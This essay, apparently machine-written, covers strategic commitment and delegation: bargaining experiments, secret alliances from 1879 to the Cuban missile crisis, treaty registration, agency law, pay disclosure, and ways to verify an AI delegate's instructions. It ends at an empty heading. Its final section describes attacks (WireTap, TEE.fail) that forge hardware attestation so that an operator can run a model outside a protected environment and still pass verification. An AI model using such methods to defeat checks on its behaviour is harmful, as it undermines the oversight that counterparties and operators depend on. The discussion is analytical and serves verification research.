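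Oddly, leaders ended up committing more often with a 1% error rate than with none. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom. The students in the error-free group seemed to understand the game after two rounds, and some then tried the other move for a change.

Bagwell's prediction failed mainly because of how the followers behaved. In his model, the follower is certain of what the leader did and ignores any report that contradicts this, but most of the students who played followers believed the report. After a report of aggression, they resisted in only 16 of 212 cases, slightly less often than followers who had seen the aggression. Leaders earn more by committing when followers behave this way. If followers always act on the report and 10% of reports are false, an aggressive leader earns 4.48 marks on average, while a normal leader earns 3.52.

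The leaders' choices at the end are statistically compatible with the mixed equilibrium, in which they are aggressive 99% or 90% of the time. There is less evidence on followers because few of them received a report of a normal move. But the leaders probably weren't randomising. In the ten-round session, the same two people made all the normal moves in the last three rounds, and they explained afterwards that this felt less risky. Followers therefore had reason to take a "normal" report seriously, because some leaders really did play that way.

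Each player had only two moves. Huck and Müller thought that with a wider range of outputs, play might settle somewhere between full commitment and none, though they considered a total loss of commitment very unlikely.

### Followers who can choose whether to look

In *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004), followers decided whether to pay to see the leader's move. Leaders kept most of the value of commitment when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. This contradicts the pure-strategy prediction that any cost destroys commitment. But the players didn't follow the mixed equilibrium either. Instead, followers looked less often as the price rose.

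*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) describes an ultimatum game that Poulsen ran with Tan. Responders committed to a smallest acceptable offer, and proposers could look at it for free. Many proposers chose not to look and offered half. Others looked, saw that the responder would accept only the largest possible offer, and still refused to make it. Responders did set higher minimums when proposers could look, but the increase was much smaller than the theory predicts.

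In other experiments, the follower cannot choose what it sees. Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) varied the probability that the second player in a bargaining game would see the first player's demand. *Noisy leadership* (Güth, Müller and Spiegel, 2006) reports a related experiment.

### The same commitment, seen and unseen

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, made the most direct comparison between visible and hidden commitments. Two players divide 100 points. Player A demands a share first, then player B demands one. If the demands total at most 100, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

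If B sees A's demand before answering, A can demand 99, and B's best response is to take the remaining 1. If A knows that B won't see the demand, the two are in effect choosing at the same time, and the obvious outcome is 50 each. B can therefore gain by refusing to look, as long as A knows B has refused.

The experiment's 254 participants, recruited from across the University of Copenhagen, played 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners. In one version, B decided whether to look and A learned of the decision before making a demand. In another, B decided at the same point but A didn't find out.

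| | A knows B's decision | A does not know |
|---|---|---|
| How often B refused to look | 70.7% | 18.2% |
| A's average demand when B refused | 49.6 | 59.9 |
| B's average earnings after refusing | 46.3 | 21.4 |
| B's average earnings after looking | 31.2 | 33.7 |

Refusing to look at A's demand raised B's earnings by about 15 points when A knew about the refusal and lowered them by about 12 when A didn't. When A couldn't see whether B had chosen to look, A demanded about 60 either way. A player B who couldn't see this demand typically asked for about half, so the two demands often added up to more than 100 and both players got nothing. Firm A had a similar problem in the quantity example when its delegate followed a mandate for 6 units that firm B couldn't see.

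Not all the B players understood this from the start. When A could see whether B looked, fewer than 40% of B players refused to look in the first round, but more than 85% refused by the end. When A couldn't see this, most B players looked from the first round onwards. Poulsen suggests that people start out believing that information is always good and need time to unlearn this.

These results fit the theory well, but the other side could easily accept this commitment because it led to an equal split. A demanded more than half in only 5 of the 382 cases in which B openly refused to look. A player who commits to taking nearly everything could meet more resistance.

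### Does an unseen first move still count?

Experiments have found that the order of two moves can change how people play even when neither player sees the other's move before choosing, although game theory normally treats the order as irrelevant in that case. Poulsen and Roos cite examples from Güth, Huck and Rapoport (1998), Weber, Camerer and Knez (2006) and Huck and Müller (2005). Experimenters call this a physical timing effect, or "virtual observability", because people seem to act partly as if they could see the earlier move. One possible explanation is that when a game has several equilibria, players use the order of moves to choose one that favours whoever went first.

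Such an effect could give a hidden mandate some force. A rival that knew a principal had already settled its mandate might adapt to its guess about the terms, much as if it had read them.

Poulsen and Roos tested for the effect by adding a version in which A made a demand before B decided whether to look. As in the hidden version, A didn't know B's decision, so only the timing differed. On average, B refused to look 11.2% of the time in this version, compared with 18.2% when B decided first. The gap appeared mostly in the early rounds and had largely gone by the ninth. After allowing for repeated choices by the same people, they found no significant difference.

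They give two reasons why timing might have mattered little in this game. Refusing to look never helps B if A can't see the refusal, so an early move has nothing to reinforce. The game also puts B in a weak position, whereas timing effects seem strongest when the players are in similar positions and need something to break the tie. The result therefore doesn't rule out a timing effect in other bargains.

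### Delegates with visible and hidden contracts

Fershtman and Gneezy came closest to testing delegation itself. They ran ultimatum games in which a player sent another participant to bargain for them. A written schedule tied the delegate's pay to how much money she brought back. Her pay came from a separate budget, so hiring her didn't reduce what the player earned from the bargain. If the two sides failed to agree, the delegate got nothing. Each participant played only once.

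In theory, a responder with a visible contract can take almost everything by paying the delegate only if she secures the largest possible share. According to Poulsen's account of the results, responders' share of the money rose from 39.2% without a delegate to 48.8% with a delegate whose contract the proposer could read, while proposers' share fell from 49.2% to 39.4%.

No responder chose the contract the theory recommends. Most rewarded the delegate for bringing back more but stopped far short of demanding everything. This may have been prudent, because a responder with a visible contract is in effect making a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and people often reject greedy demands even when doing so leaves them worse off.

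With hidden contracts, Fershtman and Gneezy found the opposite: responders lost by delegating, because proposers expected the delegate to accept lower offers. Katz's theorem gives no reason to expect such a loss, but the proposers' expectation made sense under these pay rules, because a delegate who earns nothing from a rejection and a little from a bad deal will usually take the bad deal. Responders couldn't use the contract in Koçkesen and Ok's example, which pays the delegate for rejecting a low offer. Proposers might treat a delegate with a hidden contract more cautiously if they knew that her principal could reward her for rejecting an offer, or order her to reject it.

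Proposers also did better with delegates, and 75% hired one when they had the choice. Commitment can't explain this advantage because a proposer already makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Fershtman and Gneezy think some responders were reluctant to reject a low offer because doing so would also deprive the delegate of her pay. An AI delegate has no pay to lose, so this part of the advantage probably wouldn't carry over.

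### From the laboratory to contracts and AI delegates

None of the commitments in these experiments could be undone. Leaders couldn't reopen the envelope, and Fershtman and Gneezy's players couldn't renegotiate their delegates' pay. In 2007 Poulsen knew of no other experiment that modelled how a player becomes committed, and he listed renegotiation as a question for future work. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about visibility, but almost none about what happens when commitments are secretly changed.

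The players also knew more about how reliable their information was than most rivals do. Huck and Müller told their students exactly how often reports would be wrong, and the followers opened the envelope after each round to check. A company facing a competitor's delegate may not know how reliable its view of the mandate is, and it may never find out whether it was right. Without that feedback, the first rounds may be a better guide to how companies behave than the last. In the first rounds, most leaders didn't commit when 10% of reports were wrong.

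Participants earned about 25 marks in Berlin and about $31 in Copenhagen, for roughly an hour or less. Larger stakes might lead people to think harder about what a report proves, or to hire someone who would. But real contracts are harder to understand than these games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with a market experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in which many players waited to choose their output even though choosing early was always better. Poulsen and Roos think the value of commitment may have been harder to see in that experiment because players had to work out how two firms' outputs affect profits.

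Applying the results to AI is harder still. Commitment survived a 10% error rate because people trusted a one-word report, and because leaders learned this by playing against them. A rival that uses a language model might be just as trusting, or it might reason like Bagwell's follower, and then showing it the mandate would achieve little.

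## The historical record of secret treaties

Nobody in the laboratory experiments could secretly undo a commitment. Governments can, and their archives sometimes show later what they promised and to whom.

An alliance treaty resembles a delegation contract because it commits a government to something it may not want to do when the time comes, such as fighting over another country's border. Governments often sign one to change a rival state's behaviour. But an alliance has no delegate, because each ally carries out its own promise, like a player in Gerratana and Koçkesen's models who signs a side contract with an outsider and then acts in person. No court can force a government to go to war, so a government keeps its promise only while it cares about its reputation or still shares its ally's interests.

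An alliance is also useful for more than commitment, since even a secret ally can send an army. In the market with firms A and B, by contrast, a mandate to make 6 units is useless to A if B can't see it.

### The alliance of 1879

Germany and Austria-Hungary signed a defensive alliance on 7 October 1879. If Russia attacked either of them, the other had to help with its whole army. If some other power attacked, the ally only had to stay neutral, unless Russia joined in. Article IV required both governments to keep the treaty secret. It also provided that, if Russia's armaments became threatening, the allies would tell Tsar Alexander II, "at least confidentially", that they would treat an attack on one as an attack on both.

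The tsar learned of the alliance much sooner than that. Kaiser Wilhelm I told him privately in a letter of 4 November, two weeks after the ratification, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Dual Alliance with Austria (October 7, 1879)*. *The Secret Treaties of Austria-Hungary* (Pribram, 1921), which draws on the Vienna archives, recounts that the Austrian foreign minister also told Britain the main idea that autumn. Russia was the state the alliance was supposed to deter, and it knew almost at once, so secrecy did little to weaken the deterrent.

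Secrecy was also useful to the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who wanted protection against Russia without losing its friendship. *The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith, 2025) offers a formal model of this kind of problem. An alliance adds to its members' strength, but it can also reveal that a state others thought friendly is an adversary. The model predicts that some allies will hide their pacts when there is enough uncertainty about who sides with whom.

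Bismarck's later treaties fit this description. In 1881, while negotiating an agreement with Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary secretly declared that their own alliance would remain binding as if the new agreement did not exist. In 1887 Germany signed the Reinsurance Treaty with Russia and hid even its existence from Austria-Hungary. Archibald Cary Coolidge, the American editor of Pribram's book, wrote that the treaty's later disclosure made a "painful" impression in Austria.

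Germany and Austria-Hungary published their 1879 alliance treaty on 3 February 1888, during tension with Russia over Bulgaria. The tsar's government learned little from this, since it already knew about the alliance. But publication informed others, including the Russian public, France and the allies' own parliaments, and made it harder for either ally to abandon the treaty quietly. The published text left out the article setting the treaty's duration, so readers could not tell when it would expire. The original term was five years, with a three-year extension if neither side asked for talks.

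Russia did not attack Austria-Hungary in the years after the treaty was published. This is weak evidence that publication prevented an attack, because Russia had not attacked while the treaty was secret either.

The rival alliance between France and Russia was closer to a true hidden contract. Their military convention, drafted in 1892, committed both countries to mobilise at once, without consulting each other first, if any member of the Triple Alliance (Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy) mobilised. This was potentially a strong deterrent, but the last clause required both sides to keep all the terms "rigorously secret". In 1899 they agreed to hide even the existence of their arrangements, although the tsar and the French president had publicly called their nations allies two years earlier. The French government published the texts only after the Russian Empire fell.

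Germany therefore knew the alliance existed but could not read its terms, much as player 1 can see that player 2 has hired a delegate. German generals still planned for a two-front war, because they could infer from French and Russian interests roughly what the two countries must have promised each other.

### Italy's promise to France

Italy joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance in 1882. The alliance's existence soon became public, though its terms did not. Its main value to Germany was its effect on France, which could not hope for Italian help in a war of revenge and risked an Italian attack if it started one.

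By 1902 Italy and France had settled most of their quarrels, and France wanted to know whether Italy would really fight. The French ambassador in Rome, Camille Barrère, described the negotiations in a 1912 report that Pribram's book reprints. The Italian foreign minister, Giulio Prinetti, tried to persuade the German chancellor to change the text of the alliance before its renewal. When the chancellor refused, Prinetti sought an understanding with France.

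On 4 June 1902 Italy assured the French government that the Triple Alliance contained nothing aggressive towards France and that the rumoured additional protocols did not exist. The statement about protocols was true in a narrow sense. In 1887 Germany had promised, in a separate document, to favour Italian annexation of French territory in certain wars. As Coolidge points out, the allies moved these provisions into the main treaty in 1891, so no separate protocol remained.

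The three allies renewed their treaty on 28 June. Prinetti and Barrère then exchanged letters promising that Italy and France would each stay strictly neutral if one or more powers attacked the other. Italy would stay neutral even if France declared war first, provided that a direct provocation had forced France to defend its honour or security. The letters are dated 1 November, but the Italian Foreign Ministry's edition of its diplomatic documents dates the agreement to 30 June, two days after the renewal.

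Italy made its deal with the rival, France, and kept it secret from its partners, Germany and Austria-Hungary. In the models of secret renegotiation, by contrast, the two parties to a contract change it without the rival's knowledge. Italy's deal is closer to Schelling's example of the seller who finds the third party to the bet and buys the release. The agreement was meant to reassure France, which could read it. Italy benefited from secrecy because its partners would have had less reason to support its claims in North Africa and the Balkans if they had seen the letters.

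Italy's allies had some warning. In 1896 Italy had told both of them that it could not take part in a war against Britain and France together, and they had refused to acknowledge the message. At the Algeciras conference on Morocco in 1906, Italy voted with France. Coolidge writes that the Germans were very angry but thought it unwise to show it.

Few people outside the governments knew what the letters contained. Barrère wrote in 1912 that the public knew for certain only that Franco-Italian agreements existed. When Italy published the text after the war, the January 1920 newspaper article *Italy and France* treated the neutrality pledge as a new disclosure but said it was unlikely to surprise the great powers' foreign offices.

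Italy was making promises to other powers too. Salvemini, in *La politica estera italiana dal 1871 al 1915*, notes that Britain made its own concession on the understanding that Italy had no arrangements with other powers against British interests in the Mediterranean. In 1913 Italy signed a naval agreement with Germany and Austria-Hungary setting out how to attack the French Mediterranean fleet. Coolidge found this hard to reconcile with the 1902 letters, in which Italy had promised to make no such military arrangement.

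Italy stayed neutral in 1914 and joined the war on France's side in 1915. The 1902 letters gave France a strong claim to that initial neutrality, but Italy might well have stayed out without them. It argued publicly that its allies had started the war, so its defensive treaty with them did not apply. It also had a long coastline exposed to the British navy and wanted Austrian territory.

### The protocol of 1939

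On 23 August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a ten-year non-aggression pact, which they published, and a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. The protocol placed Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere and Lithuania in the German one, and split Poland between the two.

The public pact was partly aimed at Britain and France, which had promised to defend Poland. Hitler hoped they would give up once they knew that the Soviet Union would not help them. This was a fully visible commitment, and it failed to have that effect. Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland two days later, and both Britain and France declared war after Germany invaded. (The British-Polish treaty had a secret protocol of its own, which specified that the unnamed "European Power" in the text meant Germany.)

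The secret protocol was meant to guide only the two governments that signed it, so that they could take territory without clashing. Secrecy helped because the target countries could not prepare. A German diplomat in Moscow told an American diplomat about the protocol within a day, but the Soviet invasion of 17 September still surprised the Polish government.

On 28 September the two governments secretly revised the terms, moving most of Lithuania into the Soviet sphere and giving Germany more of Poland in exchange. No outsider had relied on the original division, so neither side lost any credibility by changing it. The arrangement lasted until Germany no longer wanted it and invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The public pact still had eight years to run, so publication had not made it any more durable than the secret protocol.

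The United States published the protocol from captured German records in 1948. The Soviet government denied that it was genuine until 1989.

### The missiles in Turkey

The secret part of the deal that ended the 1962 Cuban missile crisis is probably the best argument for hiding a commitment. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that it remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return for their withdrawal. That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy told him that the United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba, and privately assured him that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months if the Soviet government kept that assurance secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles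 from Cuba.

Only a handful of the president's advisers knew about the assurance. Turkey, the other NATO allies, Congress and the vice-president did not. When Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev that put the understanding in writing, Robert Kennedy gave it back. His posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) obscured the bargain, and Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that he had altered the account on this point.

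The assurance was meant to influence Khrushchev, and he knew about it, so secrecy did not weaken it as a commitment. Secrecy made the concession easier for President Kennedy, who did not have to tell his allies that he had traded away missiles stationed in one of their countries. Khrushchev also had little need for a signed text, because he could see whether the missiles left. The United States had removed them by the end of April 1963.

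The bargain harmed people who were not party to it. Turkey had no say in an agreement about weapons on its own soil, and for years American officials and historians could read the crisis as proof that firmness alone makes an opponent back down. The secrecy also hurt Khrushchev. His colleagues in the Soviet leadership knew about the concession, but he could not announce it, so to the Chinese government and much of the world he seemed to have backed down and gained nothing in return.

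Some scholars defend secret diplomacy more broadly. Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, cites arguments that secrecy was essential to opening relations between the United States and Communist China, and to the talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo Accords. In both cases, though, the parties negotiated in secret and announced the main results. These examples support private bargaining, which lets each side explore concessions before its critics can object, more than they support agreements that stay secret after they are signed.

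### Open covenants and the duty to register

Opponents of secret treaties got their best evidence in November 1917, when the new Bolshevik government began publishing agreements from the tsarist archives. These included the 1915 treaty that promised Austrian territory to Italy for entering the war, the promise of Constantinople to Russia, and the Sykes-Picot plan to divide the Ottoman lands of the Middle East. The *Manchester Guardian* published them in English that December.

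President Woodrow Wilson answered in January 1918 with his Fourteen Points. The first called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", with no private international understandings afterwards. Taken literally, this would have ruled out confidential talks as well as secret treaties. Wilson soon explained that he objected only to secret agreements, not to private discussion of delicate matters. He and the other leaders then negotiated much of the 1919 peace settlement behind closed doors.

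Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations then required members to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, which would publish it. On paper, the penalty was severe, since no treaty would be binding until its parties had registered it.

The registration requirement created a problem for honest states. A government that regretted a treaty could claim that it was not bound because the treaty was unregistered, and lawyers disagreed about whether unregistered treaties were void. States also found ways to comply only in form. In 1920 France and Belgium registered letters confirming that they had made a military agreement, but kept the agreement itself secret.

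Article 102 of the United Nations Charter (1945) kept the duty to register and weakened the penalty. A party to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before any organ of the United Nations, including the International Court of Justice. But the treaty still binds the parties. In a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain, the Court held that failing to register an agreement, or registering it late, does not affect its validity.

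| | League Covenant, Article 18 | UN Charter, Article 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Register every new treaty at once | Register every new treaty as soon as possible |
| Penalty | The treaty is not binding until registered | No party can invoke the treaty before a UN organ |
| Main weakness | A party could use its own failure to register as an excuse | It costs nothing if the parties never want to invoke the treaty |

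Registration has worked well as a public record of treaties. The League's series contains more than 4,800 treaties, and the United Nations has registered tens of thousands. Registration has been much less effective at preventing secret agreements. The Soviet Union was a League member when it signed the 1939 protocol, and both sides carried the protocol out even though it was unregistered and therefore not binding under Article 18.

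The Charter's penalty is no more of a deterrent in such cases. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed at Sèvres that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then intervene, supposedly to separate the armies. The British prime minister tried to have every copy of the document destroyed, so he was unlikely to worry about losing the right to cite it before the Security Council. The 1962 assurance fell outside the rule because it was a spoken understanding that left no treaty to register.

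A rival who finds a treaty in the register can therefore be fairly confident about what the parties have published, but the register can't show that they have no other agreement. Coughlan and Wernerfelt saw the same problem with firms' promises that they had no side deals.

### Counting secret alliances

The individual cases date from a period when secrecy was common, or from later. Kuo found that between 1870 and 1916 more than 80% of alliance ties between states were partly or completely covert. Outside that period, there were almost no covert military treaties. An alliance counts as partly covert when outsiders know something about it but not everything, as with the Triple Alliance.

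Kuo's explanation is that a secret ally presses a government to keep its later alliances secret too. If the government signed a public alliance with another country, the secret ally would wonder why it had not received the same open promise, and whether the government would abandon it for the new partner. This pressure grows with the number of secret allies the government has.

Kuo tested this statistically on pairs of states and found that those already in secret pacts were more likely to choose secrecy for their next alliance. The finding held up when he checked whether it came from imbalances in the data, from alliances influencing one another, or from splitting agreements among several countries into pairs. It fits the pressure he describes, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that governments copied one another. His book, *Following the Leader*, reports that in any given year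 75% of states pursue the same alliance strategy, and describes countries converging on a single approach that they regard as legitimate.

Bils and Smith explain the decline of secrecy differently. After the Second World War, the division into two main blocs made most states' loyalties clear, so there was less to hide. Nuclear weapons also made a visible alliance a much stronger deterrent. This accounts for the decline in secrecy during the Cold War, but in Kuo's figures widespread secrecy ends around 1916, almost thirty years before there were nuclear weapons or two blocs. Disgust at the treaties that the Bolsheviks published might explain the earlier decline.

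Some of the drop could also reflect undiscovered treaties. Historians know a great deal about secret alliances before 1914 because three of the empires that made them collapsed and their archives opened. Governments that survived have had more opportunity to keep their treaties secret.

Bas and Schub (2016), in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, find that conflict is more likely when states have secret alliances. This fits their argument, which treats a secret alliance as private information about military strength. A state with a hidden ally expects to do well in a war, and its opponent, unaware of the ally, may expect the same, so neither sees a reason to back down.

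The result is consistent with the idea that a hidden commitment can't deter. Bils and Smith's model suggests that secret alliances also weaken the deterrent effect of public ones. One possible reason is that an enemy who knows secret alliances are common already suspects that its target has allies, so it learns less from a public announcement.

But secret alliances could also be associated with war because governments that already intend to fight keep their alliances secret. According to 1914-1918-online, secret treaties between France and Sardinia, and between Italy and Prussia, were crucial in preparing the wars of 1859 and 1866. The Prussian treaty committed Italy to join a war against Austria if Prussia began one within three months. These governments kept their plans secret because they already intended to fight, and publishing the treaties might have warned Austria.

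The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the treaties that someone leaked, that a new government published or that came before a disaster. They hear much less about secret understandings that both sides quietly kept, and nothing about those that left no record. Deterrence is especially hard to judge, because when no attack follows, the rival may never have planned one. A fair test would compare similar alliances that were published or kept secret for reasons unrelated to the danger of war. The Bolsheviks came closest to providing one when they published whatever they found in the tsar's files, but by then the countries concerned had been at war for three years.

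## What a rival can verify about a human or an AI delegate

A rival facing a delegate wants to know what the delegate's orders are, whether they might change, and whether the delegate will follow them. For human delegates, the law mostly addresses the narrower question of when an outsider can hold the principal to a deal the delegate has made. Engineers have tools that could show a rival more about an AI delegate, but most of these tools identify which program is running and reveal little about how it will behave.

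### Diplomats and their full powers

A diplomat who negotiates a treaty may carry a document called *full powers*. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's competent authority uses it to name the people who may negotiate or adopt a treaty for the state, or express its consent to be bound. The other side can see from this document who may sign, but it needn't include the diplomat's instructions on how far to go to reach an agreement, which governments normally keep secret.

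If a diplomat agrees to more than her instructions allow, her government can't use this to escape the treaty under Article 47 of the convention unless it told the other negotiating states about the limit before she gave its consent. Under Article 46, a government also can't plead that its consent broke its domestic law on who may make treaties, unless the breach was obvious and the rule was of fundamental importance.

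Many treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, which lets the government review what its diplomat signed. This protects the government from a careless diplomat, but it also makes delegating to her a weaker commitment, because the government still makes the final decision. A parliament that must ratify the treaty can strengthen the commitment if its members want more than the government does, because the other side can read their speeches and count their votes.

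### Secret limits on an agent's authority

Private law has a comparable rule, called *apparent authority*. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines it as an agent's power to affect the principal's legal position when an outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal conveyed.

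The U.S. Supreme Court's 1869 decision in *Butler v. Maples* illustrates this. During the Civil War, a Memphis firm hired a man named Shepherd to buy cotton in Desha County, Arkansas. Under their written agreement, he was to pay an average of no more than 30 cents a pound. The firm also told him not to pay more than 35 cents or risk its money on cotton that might burn before it reached a boat. Shepherd bought 144 bales from Maples where they lay, at 40 cents a pound, without mentioning his instructions. Ninety bales burned, and the firm refused to pay for them.

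The Court sided with Maples. The firm had given Shepherd a general power to buy cotton in the area, and Maples had no way of knowing about the limits, which the Court called "matters between him and his principals". (It added that 40 cents was within the written agreement anyway, since the agreement capped only the average.)

A secret price limit is therefore a poor bargaining tool. The seller doesn't know about it, and if the agent exceeds it, the buyer still has to pay the price she agreed to. For the limit to count, the buyer must announce it. In Schelling's house example, a seller who knows that the agent may pay at most $16,000 can't claim to have reasonably believed she could pay $17,000. But the rule doesn't ensure that the announced limit is the real one, or prevent the buyer from raising it.

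The law also protects outsiders against only some later changes to an agent's authority. According to the American Law Institute, a dismissed agent can still bind her former principal for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe she works for him. This protects outsiders when a principal secretly restricts an agent's authority. But secret renegotiation usually loosens it, as when player 2 pays the tough delegate to accept a low offer. Player 1 benefits from that change and so has nothing to sue over.

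A principal can't easily make a delegate's authority irrevocable either. He can generally revoke it even if he promised not to. The main exception is a *power given as security*, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's collateral, which protects an interest of its holder or a third person. A principal who wants a delegate he can't dismiss therefore has to give her or a third person a real interest for her authority to protect.

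Governments get more protection than firms when an agent exceeds his authority. In a case that Justia summarises, claimants had spent $17,356 on hauling and baling cotton under a contract with an assistant Treasury agent. The Court held that the agent had no power to make the contract, and that anyone dealing with an official must take notice of the authority the law gives him. An outsider can at least look up those legal limits, but can't look up the instructions a private firm gives its agent.

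### Executive pay that competitors can read

Disclosure law sometimes lets rivals see a manager's mandate itself. American companies have had to disclose some information about executive pay since the 1930s, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules* (2026). In 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required much more detail.

Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, used that change to test the theory of strategic delegation. After the new rule, companies with large market shares in industries where firms compete on quantity began to tie part of their chief executives' pay to revenue. In the same period, spending on production in these markets rose and profit margins fell. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloomfield (2018) reports that smaller firms and firms that compete on price didn't respond this way,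 and finds no evidence that ordinary problems of motivating managers explain the pattern.

This fits the theory closely. Paying a manager for revenue makes the manager expand, which helps if competitors can read the contract and cut back, but hurts if firms compete on price. The lower margins also fit, since in the example with firms A and B both owners earn less when both use such contracts. The evidence comes from one rule change in one country, and the rule may have pushed boards towards pay formulas for other reasons. But a general push wouldn't explain why only the large firms that compete on quantity responded.

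SEC guidance confirms that companies may still withhold performance targets if publishing them would reveal confidential information and cause competitive harm. When the SEC's staff pressed Coca-Cola to publish its targets, the company abandoned its bonus formula for 2008 and paid discretionary bonuses instead. Coca-Cola's *Form 8-K* (2009) explains that competitors could have used the targets to work out its business plan and pricing strategy, and that avoiding this was worth some extra tax. *Coke's Disclosure* (Romanek, 2009) notes that other companies had already done the same. The pressure to disclose thus led Coca-Cola to replace a formula that competitors could partly see with bonuses that had no fixed terms.

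US companies may soon disclose less about executive pay. In May 2026 the SEC proposed lighter rules for companies whose publicly traded shares are worth less than $2 billion. Most public companies would qualify, according to Kesner and Weinstein's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026). These companies could, among other things, drop the narrative explanation of how they set pay (Davis Polk, *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*). A further proposal in November would usually cut the number of executives covered from five to two, still including the chief executive, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* (2026).

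### Publishing an AI delegate's prompt

The simplest way to show an AI delegate's mandate is to post its system prompt. Suppose player 2's company publishes the instruction "reject any offer below $5" and tells player 1 where to find it. This costs almost nothing, and player 1 can read the exact words, which he could rarely do with the instructions a client gives a lawyer.

A rival who sees a delegate's instructions can't tell whether the delegate is using them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers can't see what runs behind a commercial AI service. The provider could use a smaller model, a different prompt or less reasoning than it advertises, and occasional substitutions would leave no trace in the visible text, although statistical tests on many replies can sometimes detect a change of model. Even an accurate prompt may be incomplete, because users add instructions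 during a conversation and the software running the model can insert more.

Publishing the prompt still gives a rival some assurance if lying could hurt the company. A company that posts one prompt and runs another has made a false statement in writing, which a leak or a lawsuit could expose. A rival can rely on a published prompt about as much as on any other public promise.

### Testing a copy of the delegate

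If the developer has released the model's weights, the rival can download the model, give it the published prompt, and bargain with the copy as often as he likes, wiping its memory each time. He can't do this with a human delegate. If the copy rejects all of 1,000 low offers, he can be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 0.3% of offers like these. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but he can rent it by the hour.

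The result applies to the copy, but the principal may have retrained the model or attached an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that alters its behaviour, and the rival wouldn't see either change. If the principal later gives the rival the full conversation and the random numbers used to choose each word, he can run the model again and compare the replies. *DiFR* (2025) develops a check of this kind that tolerates the small numerical differences that arise when the same model runs on different machines. Song notes that such methods work only when the checker has the weights and the whole context, which customers of a closed model never have.

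### A hash fixed in advance

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and with a modern hash function nobody knows how to make two files with the same one. A principal can use this to fix a mandate without yet revealing it:

1. The principal puts the prompt in a file with a long random number and publishes the hash. (Without the random number, a rival could hash likely prompts until one matched.)
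2. The negotiation takes place.
3. The principal reveals the file, and anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

A match proves that the file existed when the principal published the hash and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the delegate used it. The principal could also publish several hashes for different mandates and later reveal whichever mandate was convenient, so the rival has to know that the principal published only one hash.

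Until the principal reveals the mandate, the rival doesn't know what it says, so its hash can't influence his offer any more than a hidden contract could. A hash is more useful when the mandate is disclosed, because a rival who reads the mandate and keeps its hash can later recognise an altered version.

Hashing a prompt takes a fraction of a second. Committing to a model's weights for zero-knowledge proofs takes longer, because the commitment must allow proofs about the weights without revealing them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model. The operator has to do this only once per model version.

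### Signed evidence from secure hardware

*Attestation* links a hash to the software a machine has loaded. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The operator loads the delegate into this area. The chip hashes the loaded files and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The rival checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the files he has read.

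Attestation identifies the software but not necessarily the source of a particular reply. *AEX* (2026) notes that attestation covers an AI service's replies only indirectly unless the application links them to the attestation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes such a link. The hardware signs the model and each party's private input, then signs a final hash that combines these with the system prompt and the output. If anyone alters the model or an input, the final signature no longer matches. Two bargainers could therefore check that a model had used both sides' confidential figures without either seeing the other's.

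Attested models run at close to normal speed, so availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sell secure hardware to cloud customers but don't offer attested replies through their main AI services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such feature. It estimates that providers could offer attested replies within two or three years if a regulator required them to. For models on personal devices, *AttestLLM* (2025) has the device's secure area check randomly chosen layers at intervals, and separately monitors the operating system to guard against replaced components and added adapters.

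In autumn 2025 researchers published two attacks that let an operator forge this evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the first, WireTap, extracted a signing key from Intel's SGX system in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers then used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network. Four weeks later, TEE.fail extended the attack to newer Intel and AMD machines. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard. She must also compromise the core of the operating system, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's attestation for AI chips, so an operator could run a model outside the protected area and still pass the check.

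Both attacks require physical access to the machine. The principal may own the machine, so this requirement gives a rival less reassurance than it may give a cloud customer who worries about strangers. Attestation is more convincing when the machine sits in the data centre of a company with no stake in the negotiation, though the rival then has to trust that company as well as the chip maker.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

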